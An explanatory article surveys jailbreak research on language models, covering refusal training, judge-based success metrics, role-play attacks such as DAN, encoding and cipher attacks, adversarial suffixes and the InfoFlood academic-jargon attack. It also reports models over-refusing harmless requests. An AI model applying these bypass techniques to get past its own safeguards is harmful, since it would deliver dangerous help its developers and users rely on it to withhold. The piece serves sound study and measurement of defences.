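# Why complex and authoritative-sounding prompts get past language models' refusals, compared with role-play and encoding jailbreaks

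## What makes a language model refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. When a user asks plainly for help with stealing passwords, for example, a chat model will usually reply that it cannot help, which is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it would refuse if the user asked plainly.

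Jailbreaks differ in style. A role-play attack asks the model to answer as a character or within a story. An encoding attack puts the request into a cipher, a code or a language that was rare in the training data. More recent work studies requests rewritten in long, technical prose that often sounds expert and cites research. Whether this style exploits a distinct weakness or the same one as older jailbreaks depends on what makes models refuse and how researchers count the cases where they don't.

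### How refusal gets into a model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and nothing in this stage specifically teaches it to refuse. Developers add refusals afterwards. The most direct way is to collect harmful requests paired with polite refusals, then adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives similar replies to similar requests. Another method, preference training, uses comparisons. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chat model toward answers that the second model rates highly. Annotators should prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and a full answer when it is ordinary. Another language model can also make the comparisons, using written principles about what a good answer looks like. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024),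 in *HarmBench*, list both kinds of preference training among the common methods and note that they often give a model a refusal mechanism that identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage safety training. In the first stage, OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult it, records the model's reasoning and answer, and discards the unsafe answers. It then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without being shown it. The second stage rewards the model for its answers. For the older o3 model, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by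 a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets a score of zero however helpful it is, while a partial answer, or a refusal with useful alternatives, can still score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that also trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

These methods make a model likely to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, rather than giving it a fixed rule, and resemblance can depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one whose wording hinted more strongly at bad intent, though one pair of prompts is too few to tell how often this happens. Inside the network, refusal depends partly on a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity whose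 strength raises or lowers the chance of refusal. Models can also over-refuse, which means declining a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one.

Chat models also normally choose each piece of text with some randomness, so they can refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, an automatic judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests; in an informal check by hand, the share was about 42%. They hypothesize that training makes harmful answers rare without ruling them out, which they call "probabilistic suppression". Some of the extra successes may only be garbled text that the judge mistook for harmful answers. Llama 2 is also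 now outdated, and they did not run the 100-try test on a newer model.

### Refusals and safety filters

The phrase "refusal classifier" runs together two pieces of machinery. A refusal is something the chat model itself writes, with the same network that writes its poems and spreadsheets. A safety filter is a classifier separate from the chat model, and its only output is a label or a score for a piece of text: allowed or not allowed. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta adapted for this job, is an example. Mazeika and colleagues draw the same line between "model-level" defences, which change the chat model, and "system-level" defences, which sit around it. In a service that uses both, a request travels like this:

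**request → input filter → chat model → output filter → user**

Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer. The input filter checks the question first. A crude filter might block it because it contains the word "kill", in which case the service returns a stock message and the chat model never runs. Otherwise, the chat model writes a reply, which may be an explanation or, if the model was poorly trained, a refusal. The output filter then checks the reply and can withhold it. Services differ in which of these parts they use, and a blocked question, a refusal and a withheld answer can look much the same to the user.

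The difference between refusal and filtering matters for jailbreak research because a change of wording that makes the chat model less likely to refuse may not change the filter's score, and vice versa. Many experiments run downloadable models on the researchers' own machines with no filter attached, so they measure only refusal. Experiments on commercial services measure the model and any filters together, often with no way to tell which part stopped a request. Refusal is still needed alongside a good filter. Mazeika and colleagues argue for combining the two because a jailbroken model can help its user get past the output filter by writing the answer in code.

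### Deciding whether an attack worked

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. An attack that gets harmful answers to 20 of 50 requests has a rate of 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate normally counts requests that got a harmful answer, not attempts that worked. An attack that succeeds only on its tenth attempt at a request scores the same for that request as one that succeeds on its first.

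Studies also need a way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Early ones searched the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a success whenever none appeared. This check is easy to run, but an answer can contain no apology and still be useless. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared the phrase search with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 requests and answers. The phrase search agreed with the experts 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless cases as successful jailbreaks.

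Scoring errors can move an attack from the bottom of a ranking to the top. Nguyen and colleagues tested several attacks, including translation into four languages with little training data. Keyword matching gave the translation attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a judge model gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Of the 50 answers the team checked, 31 only translated the request back into English.

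A judge model is a language model that receives the original request and the answer, with scoring instructions, and returns a verdict. The instructions that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) published in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* are among the most widely used. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

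score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the request is for a bread recipe and the model replies with a fluent paragraph about the pleasures of baking, without quantities or steps. Keyword matching counts a success. The judge might give 1 out of 5 for specificity, which becomes 0, and 4 out of 5 for being convincing, which becomes 0.75. The score is then 0.375, below the cut-off of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On average it overshot the human score by about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, where keyword matching overshot by 0.48. Keyword matching also ranked 17 jailbreak methods in an order that correlated negatively with the human one.

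Judge models make mistakes, and their error rate depends on the answers they grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each; it matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. Judges that return one overall verdict did worse. On the harder set, which left out explicit refusals, human labellers rejected roughly a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's method reported. Both sets are small and English-only, and JADES's developers built one of them.

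*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much bleaker result: measured against more than 6,000 human labels, four established automatic judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Part of the gap arises because the annotators saw only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the easy cases, especially plain refusals. The annotators also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Souly and colleagues instead ask whether the answer would help an attacker, so the same answer can be correctly judged harmful under one definition and harmless under the other.

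### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

Most papers take their test requests from a few public collections. AdvBench has 520 requests written by a language model. Many are repetitive; Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories. It pairs each request with a harmless one on the same topic, so researchers can also detect models that refuse too much. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve an image, and some of its text requests come with a long passage of context.

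An attack's success rate depends on which set of requests it is tested on, partly because some requests labeled harmful are not. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the political requests in another study's test set and found that only one in ten clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to break. Newer models sometimes comply even with the JailbreakBench requests when no attack is used, according to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), possibly because safety policies have changed since 2024.

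The model and its version matter even more. Chao and colleagues found that one popular hand-written jailbreak worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, but on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had already patched its models against it. All four models are now long out of date, so these rates are evidence about models from 2023 and 2024. Small test settings also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length alone could change success rates by up to 30% under the older keyword scoring.

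Then there is the number of attempts, where simple arithmetic does a lot of work. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.8, and the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. At least one success in ten therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.107, about 89%. In general, for a chance p per attempt and K attempts,

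P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

so the same attack could appear in one paper at 20%, in another at 67% (five attempts) and in a third at 89%. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance. If the 20% instead means that one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, ten attempts still give 20%. Real test sets lie somewhere between, and a single-attempt rate cannot simply be converted into a ten-attempt one.

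Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten independent harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as one reason attacks that generate many candidate answers look stronger than they are.

Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new method scored 89% and an established rival scored 31%. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance per try is enough for a 98% success rate. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two figures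 are only roughly comparable, because the judges differed and the test set was the one with the doubtful political requests. Still, a claim that a style of writing defeats refusal needs evidence that the rewritten request outperforms the plain one when both are sent the same number of times to the same model and scored by the same judge.

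## How do role-play and encoding attacks get past refusals?

Role-play attacks leave the harmful question readable but change the setting around it, while encoding attacks disguise the question itself. Most measurements of both date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how current products behave. These measurements also led to the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work.

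### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes one kind of failure to "competing objectives". A chat model goes through several kinds of training, which reward it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The attacker words the request so that a refusal would go against what the model learned about continuing text or following instructions.

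Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant to refuse all questions about bread. A user asks how to bake a loaf and tells the assistant to start its answer with a cheerful promise to help. The assistant writes the promise because it is harmless in itself and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. A model writes its answer piece by piece, so the assistant then has to continue from that promise. In the ordinary writing it learned from, a refusal almost never follows such a promise, so it gives the recipe.

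Safety training doesn't remove this pull, because developers deliberately keep the older aims in the training goal. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that they describe as the basis for GPT-4. In outline, OpenAI trained it to maximise

human-preference score − β × (drift from the original model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set how much each part counts. The last two parts keep the model fluent while it chases a higher score, but they also reward it for continuing text much as the original model would. A bigger model trained toward the same goal would have the same conflict, which is why Wei and colleagues doubt that size alone will fix it.

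They call the second kind of failure "mismatched generalisation". A model's original training text covers a huge range of languages, file formats and codes. Safety training uses far less data, probably mostly in ordinary sentences, so the model can understand kinds of input on which it was never taught to refuse. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, which turns the word "bread" into "YnJlYWQ=". A model that has seen enough Base64 online can read a question written this way but may never have seen one refused.

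Wei and colleagues tested this account using attacks they designed based on both principles, along with popular ones from a jailbreak-sharing site. They took 32 harmful requests, based on the developers' own safety tests, and sent each to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5, both unaltered and in up to 29 altered versions. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. The unaltered requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude.

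The most informative comparisons changed one detail of an attack. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer agreeably worked on 22% of the requests, while telling it to begin with "Hello!" worked on 6%. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the opposite rules worked on none. Base64 worked on 34% when both the question and the answer were encoded, but on only 9% when just the question was. These differences match what the account predicts, though with only 32 requests, 22% is seven requests and 6% is two.

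Combining the two principles was far more effective. An attack that mixed Base64 with several demands about the form of the answer worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. Its rates were similar, 93% and 87%, on 317 new requests that the team had not seen while designing it. Every request in the smaller set got past both models' refusals with at least one attack, although each had 28 chances to do so.

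This evidence supports the account only indirectly, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not inspect the companies' models or safety data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes of jailbreaks were not sufficiently understood.

### Role-play, from DAN to automated personas

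The best-known role-play attack is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which ChatGPT users were sharing on Reddit by January 2023. It casts ChatGPT as DAN, a character free of OpenAI's rules, and repeats this many times. Wei and colleagues treat it as a case of competing objectives. Its many instructions for playing the part draw on the model's training to follow instructions. It also has the model start its replies with DAN's name, which works like the agreeable opening.

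DAN soon had many variants. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites over a year, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They grouped these by similar wording, took five from each of the 11 largest groups, and tested each prompt on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, 68.5% of the attempts succeeded on average.

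That figure should be compared with a baseline of 41.0%, the share of the same questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak. Many of the questions asked for legal or financial advice or for help with political campaigns, which the model rarely refused. The jailbreaks' effect is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where they raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. For political campaigning they lowered it slightly, partly because some personas led the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

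Shen and colleagues also found that jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts. But among the 55 jailbreaks they tested, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write personas suited to particular kinds of harm, such as a propagandist for disinformation. They estimated that writing a good persona by hand took one to four hours. They tested 43 kinds of harm and collected 45 answers for each from every model. With these personas, the share of answers that a judge model marked harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open model Vicuna.

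Shah and colleagues report a 185-fold increase for GPT-4, but the baseline of 0.23% is only two answers out of 860. Some of their test questions were also mild. One asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. Part of the increase therefore comes from the persona making answers more harmful rather than getting past refusals. But their judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a check against human labels, so it probably undercounted the attack's successes.

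Developers responded quickly, but their first defences were rather crude. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including the ones that worked on GPT-4, but it also refused a harmless question asked in the same way. In the study by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 cut the average jailbreak success rate from 68.5% to 10.3%. With many of the old jailbreaks attached, the new version would not even say what 1 + 1 is. Apparently the model, or a filter, had learned to recognise the jailbreaks without assessing the question. Rewording the same jailbreaks raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%.

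### Encoding, from Base64 to invented alphabets

Base64 itself did not work for long as an attack. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried it on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got past refusal on 0.19% of the 520 AdvBench requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added a defence against it, though their requests also differed from those Wei and colleagues used.

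Translation worked much better. The researchers machine-translated the same requests into twelve languages, translated GPT-4's answers back into English and labelled them by hand. In English, 1% of the requests succeeded. In Zulu, 53% did, and 79% succeeded in at least one of four languages with little training data (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). Only 11% succeeded in at least one of Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi, which also gave each request four chances, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that GPT-4's safety training covered some languages much better than others.

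Using a low-resource language can also leave the attacker without a usable answer. For about two-thirds of the Hmong and Guarani requests, GPT-4 neither refused nor gave a usable answer. Often it only identified the language or translated the text. Yong and colleagues suggest that faulty machine translation and GPT-4's weaker command of these languages may be causes, but they did not study either in depth.

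In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), Yuan, Jiao and colleagues tested ciphers and computer codes on 11 kinds of unsafe request. Their most successful code for English replaced each character with its number in a standard table called ASCII, so "bread" became 98 114 101 97 100. With this code, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 23.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.

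Yuan and colleagues' cipher prompts also told the model to act as a cipher expert and showed it a few examples of unsafe answers. The team then tested a version that kept the role of an expert who communicated in code but put all the text in plain English. On requests about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time with this version, 68.3% with the ASCII code, and 1.0% with the unsafe examples but no mention of ciphers. The team suggested that models may have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that much of the effect came from the role-play, which would make the attack partly a role-play jailbreak.

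In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced only the words most likely to cause a refusal with ASCII art, which is letters drawn with keyboard characters. They report harmful answers from all five models they tested, even though the models could barely read the art. GPT-4 did best, recognising 25% of single characters and 3% of strings of two to four. Jiang and colleagues argue that the models guessed the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

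Base64 and Morse code are already known, so developers can include them in safety training. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) instead invented a new code for each attempt. They replaced letters with other letters or with numbers, taught the model the replacements within the conversation, and then asked the question in the new alphabet. The attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 HarmBench requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where success meant that at least one of 20 attempts worked. Human reviewers removed answers that an automatic judge had wrongly marked as harmful. With a single attempt, the success rate was less than half that. A set of 11 older encodings, each tried once, succeeded on 20.9% of the requests.

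### Why encoding can grow stronger with capability

An encoded request can only cause harm if the model understands it. Roughly,

success rate = (share of requests the model can read) × (share of those it answers harmfully)

If an older model could read 10% of the requests in some cipher and gave harmful answers to half of those, the attack would succeed 5% of the time. A newer model that could read 90% and gave harmful answers at the same rate would be jailbroken 45% of the time, even though its safety training was no worse. To get back to 5%, its developers would have to cut harmful answers from half of the requests it can read to about one in 18.

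Comparisons between older models fit this pattern. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5's replies were off topic or showed that the model hadn't understood, while none of GPT-4's were. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 couldn't hold a sensible conversation in Morse code or in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, while GPT-4 could about 90% of the time.

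Newer models are even better at reading encoded prompts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave Claude models multiple-choice science questions wrapped in 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. In transcripts, the larger Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that Haiku could not. This Anthropic experiment measured whether the models could still do the work under a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak would get past their refusals. Better safety training can still reduce the chance that a model complies with a prompt it has decoded.

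Huang and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their invented alphabets by changing how many letters they replaced. Smaller models understood and refused requests with only a few letters replaced, but produced gibberish when nearly all of them were. The attack worked best in between. Within most model families, it succeeded more often against the more capable model than the weaker one when each was tested at its best setting for the attack.

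They doubt that mismatched generalisation is the whole explanation. They suggest that translating to and from the new alphabet takes up so much of the model's limited computation that it gets worse at everything else, including recognising harm. In support, they show that models score lower on a general-knowledge test as the alphabet gets harder. This explanation resembles the later claim that dense prose causes information overload, but the evidence doesn't establish it even for ciphers. Mismatched generalisation also predicts that the attack will work, because no safety training could have covered an alphabet invented minutes earlier.

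### Marks that a filter can learn

Role-play and encoding attacks both have features that a defender can look for besides the harmful question. Popular personas repeat the same phrases, which is how Shen and colleagues sorted them into groups. Encoded requests rarely resemble what normal users type. A developer can train a model or a safety filter to react to these features, and GPT-3.5's refusal to add 1 and 1 suggests that OpenAI did something like this.

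Role-play and encoding are not perfectly reliable signs of an attack. Most jailbreaks in the collection by Shen and colleagues were close in meaning to ordinary requests to play a game or tell a story, so a filter that blocked all role-play would annoy many harmless users. Programmers also have good reasons to paste Base64 into chatbots.

It is also easier to detect that a message is encoded than to decode it. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't identify a harmful request written in it. Huang and colleagues tested this by placing three different models as filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A filter based on GPT-4o mini lowered the attack's success rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests written in the invented alphabet.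 One based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks, but also blocked 96% of the harmless requests. Equal capability did not solve the problem, since a filter based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself blocked no harmless requests but lowered the success rate by only 10 points.

Huang and colleagues count the Haiku result as a failure because the filter refused almost everything. But blocking the format outright might do little harm if a service's customers never write in invented alphabets. A service can't block the format when the attack is written in clear, grammatical English.

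A third early family of attacks was the easiest to spot. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a computer search to find a string of characters, usually nonsense to a human reader, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Strings found on open models sometimes worked on closed ones. Shah and colleagues quote success rates of 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2 for the best of these attacks, though Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that Zou's team counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which overcounts. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried such strings on five newer models, and the strings worked on between 0.3% and 13.1% of HarmBench requests. The natural defence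 is a perplexity check, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text and flags whatever scores too high. Random-looking characters score very high, unlike fluent role-play.

### How current models fare

Role-play still works on newer models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, lists role-play and templates as one of the two most successful categories of attack, averaged over the systems it covers. The other is "wrappers and schemas", which place the request inside a fixed structure. Across all attacks, about 15% to 23% of answers were unsafe, depending on the type of harm. For comparison, 1.6% of answers about violent crime were unsafe without any attack. For sexual content, the attacks lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 20.3% to 17.7%, so some of them evidently still make models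 more cautious.

Success rates can be much lower for particular models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports rates near zero on both models for six fixed ways of rewriting a request. The study's adaptive attacks, which revised each attempt based on the model's last reply, did best against both. An attempt counted as a success only if four of five judges called the answer harmful, and the rates are shares of attempts rather than of requests. Both choices tend to lower the rates.

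Filters now block some of these attacks. When Zhu and colleagues combined their 28 jailbreaks with harmful biology questions and ran the exchanges through the safety filter that Anthropic uses in its products, most of the jailbreaks seldom got past it. However, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents harmful answers obtained by cipher from GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash through their ordinary interfaces. Its handful of examples shows that the attack is possible, but not that it works often.

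These results may look so uneven because some attacks are fixed and others adapt. A developer who has seen DAN or Base64 can train a model against it, and a fixed rewrite then stops working. An attacker who keeps changing the request can look for something the training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on Wei and colleagues to propose that a model may block several attacks individually and still fail when they are combined, because its safety training never covered the combination. The strongest attack in the 2023 experiment was also a combination, and Wei and colleagues expected combinations to be the hardest attacks to defend against because there are so many ways to make one.

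## What happens when a request is rewritten in dense academic prose?

In 2025, researchers reported that rewriting harmful requests in long, jargon-filled academic prose could get them past the refusals of several chat models. They attributed this to "information overload", meaning that excessive linguistic complexity weakens refusal. Earlier studies had used "overload" in different senses for other attacks.

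### Two earlier kinds of overload

In psychology, cognitive load theory holds that people have limited working memory and learn and reason worse when a task demands more than it can hold. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, proposed that a demanding prompt might affect a language model in a similar way and stop it from noticing harm. They altered harmful requests by translating them into other languages, swapping their most sensitive words for milder ones, or asking the model to reason backwards from an outcome to the actions behind it.

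The backwards reasoning raised the success rate on the AdvBench requests from 0% to 88.3% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and from 0.2% to 43.5% for the larger of two Llama 2 models. These figures come from keyword matching, so they are probably too high. Both models are also long out of date.

Xu and colleagues did not measure the load on the models, and a request with one word replaced takes little more work to read than the original. They explained the effect of milder wording by suggesting that some models recognise harmful requests mainly by surface features, such as particular words. Ordinary paraphrasing, which could leave those words in place, did not generally raise the success rate. Mismatched generalisation explains the results of translating requests just as well, and they describe the backwards reasoning as an objective that competes with safety.

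Some of their results count against overload as the explanation. In one experiment, they put a harmless exchange in one language before a harmful request in another. Most of the models usually refused when the request was in English, even though the foreign-language exchange gave them more to process. In another experiment, adding a worked example of a refusal to the prompt gave GPT-3.5 more to read, but the success rate of the backwards-reasoning attack fell from 88.3% to 46.5%.

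Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, used "overload" more literally. Before the harmful request, they had the model decode meaningless strings of characters using a table. The request stayed in plain English, unlike in an encoding attack. They reasoned, much as Huang and colleagues did about invented alphabets, that the extra task would use up computation the model needed to recognise harm. The task raised the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 1% to 64%, as scored by a judge model. It never worked on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench requests. Xu and colleagues point out that Llama 2 also refuses many harmless requests, so it may have resisted because it is overly cautious, not because it had spare capacity.

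Dong and colleagues varied the size of the decoding task to test whether more load led to more harmful answers, and the results were mixed. Giving the model more strings to decode raised the attack's success rate, but the rate went up and down as the table grew. As the theory predicts, the attack needed more strings to reach its highest success rate against a large version of the Qwen2.5 model than against a small one. Longer strings made the models more accurate at decoding, which suggests a lighter load, yet on one of two models they let the attack succeed with a smaller table.

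The study's best evidence for overload is that Llama 3 8B carried out harmless instructions about as well after the chore as without it, and sometimes better. Dong and colleagues suggest that a shortage of computation harms safety before it harms ordinary work. Competing objectives could also explain the result, since a model that has just obeyed one instruction may be more likely to obey the next. That would help harmful requests succeed without hurting performance on harmless ones.

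A third study, *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024), has nearly the same name as the first. It also starts from cognitive load theory, but targets a model's ability to learn new tasks from its prompt. It reports success rates of up to 99.99% on models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The InfoFlood experiment

The 2025 attack, InfoFlood, has no foreign language and no decoding chore. It changes the register of a request, which is its level of formality and the kind of vocabulary it uses. A household question shows the difference. Written plainly, it might be:

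> How do I get limescale out of my kettle?

In academic prose, it could become:

> With regard to the maintenance of domestic water-heating appliances, which procedures have proved efficacious in dissolving calcium carbonate accretions from interior surfaces, and what physicochemical considerations should inform the selection of a suitably mild organic acid?

Vinegar is a good answer to both versions, but the second is four times as long and it is harder to tell that it's about a kettle. InfoFlood goes much further. In one example, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news article *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, a 13-word request grew to 194 words.

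In *InfoFlood* (2025), Yadav, Jin and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and JailbreakHub, the last of which comes from the same project as Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks. When a rewritten request failed, the program revised it and tried again. GPT-4 scored the answers, and only the top score of 10 counted as a success.

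| Model and test set | InfoFlood | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, JailbreakBench | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, JailbreakHub | 63% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, JailbreakHub | 69.5% | 72% |

These results are good evidence that the complete attack worked on GPT-4o, because the strict cut-off should have excluded answers that merely failed to refuse. InfoFlood's lead over the other attacks is harder to interpret, for three reasons.

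The judge gave its top score of 10 only to comprehensive answers, and InfoFlood's rewriting also adds a request for a comprehensive answer. Suppose two attacks each get past refusal on 90 of 100 requests, but only one includes a request for thoroughness. That one might score 10 on 85 requests and the other on only 60, a gap of 25 points even though both were equally good at preventing refusals. The attacks InfoFlood was compared with could well have lost points this way. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) finds that current jailbreaks commonly fail because the answer is unhelpful, mainly because the attacks introduce so much irrelevant material. It also finds that such material can mislead automatic judges.

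The attacks also had different numbers of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be about 96%, so three extra attempts could in principle produce the whole gap on AdvBench. Extra attempts usually help less than this, but Yadav and colleagues would need to give every attack the same number of attempts to show how much of the lead comes from the rewriting.

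Yadav and colleagues didn't compare dense academic prose with a cipher or a plain persona attack. Its lead over the attacks they did test therefore can't show whether it works better than those older jailbreaks.

### Was it the complexity?

In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign article, Yadav asks whether a model will answer a question buried in jargon "because it doesn't really understand what the question means". That can't be the full explanation, because a model that didn't understand the question couldn't give the detailed, relevant answer needed to score a 10. Overload could explain the results only if the prose stopped the model from recognising harm but still let it work out what the user wants.

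InfoFlood's rewriting makes the request more complex, but it also adds invented citations, puts the request in the past tense, presents it as research and includes ethical disclaimers. Any of these additional changes might weaken refusal without dense prose. Yadav and colleagues report no test, in the main text or appendices, that removes them one at a time. Their comparison of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model) can't separate their effects either if every rewritten request contains them all.

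Press coverage also doesn't separate the effect of jargon from the effects of the prompts' other features. 404 Media's *Researchers Jailbreak AI by Flooding It With Bullshit Jargon* opens by listing complicated questions, academic jargon and nonexistent sources together, but its subheading attributes the jailbreak only to "big words".

The past tense, rather than the academic prose, could plausibly explain InfoFlood's success. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into code that others can run, lists a reported success rate of 88% on GPT-4o for an attack that only rewords requests in the past tense, without adding jargon. InfoFlood scored 86% on the same model and test set, JailbreakBench. The figures come from different papers with different test procedures, so they can't establish that the tense accounts for all of InfoFlood's success. The past-tense attack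 also works less well on some models. When Dong and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, their judge model rated the answers harmful for only 6% of the JailbreakBench requests.

Presenting a request as legitimate work can also have a large effect by itself. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested short additions to 250 requests on a small medical model. Without them, the model gave harmful answers 29.0% of the time. Describing the request as a medical exam question raised this to 53.1%. Repeating the request, which adds length but no content, raised it to only 37.3%. Telling the model to ignore its rules made no statistically significant difference. MedGemma-4B is much smaller than GPT-4o, and a medical model may be unusually likely to answer exam questions, so the same pattern might not hold for general chat models.

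An experiment could separate complexity from the other changes by using four versions of each request:

| | Plain prose | Dense prose |
|---|---|---|
| Without citations, research frame and so on | A | B |
| With them | C | D |

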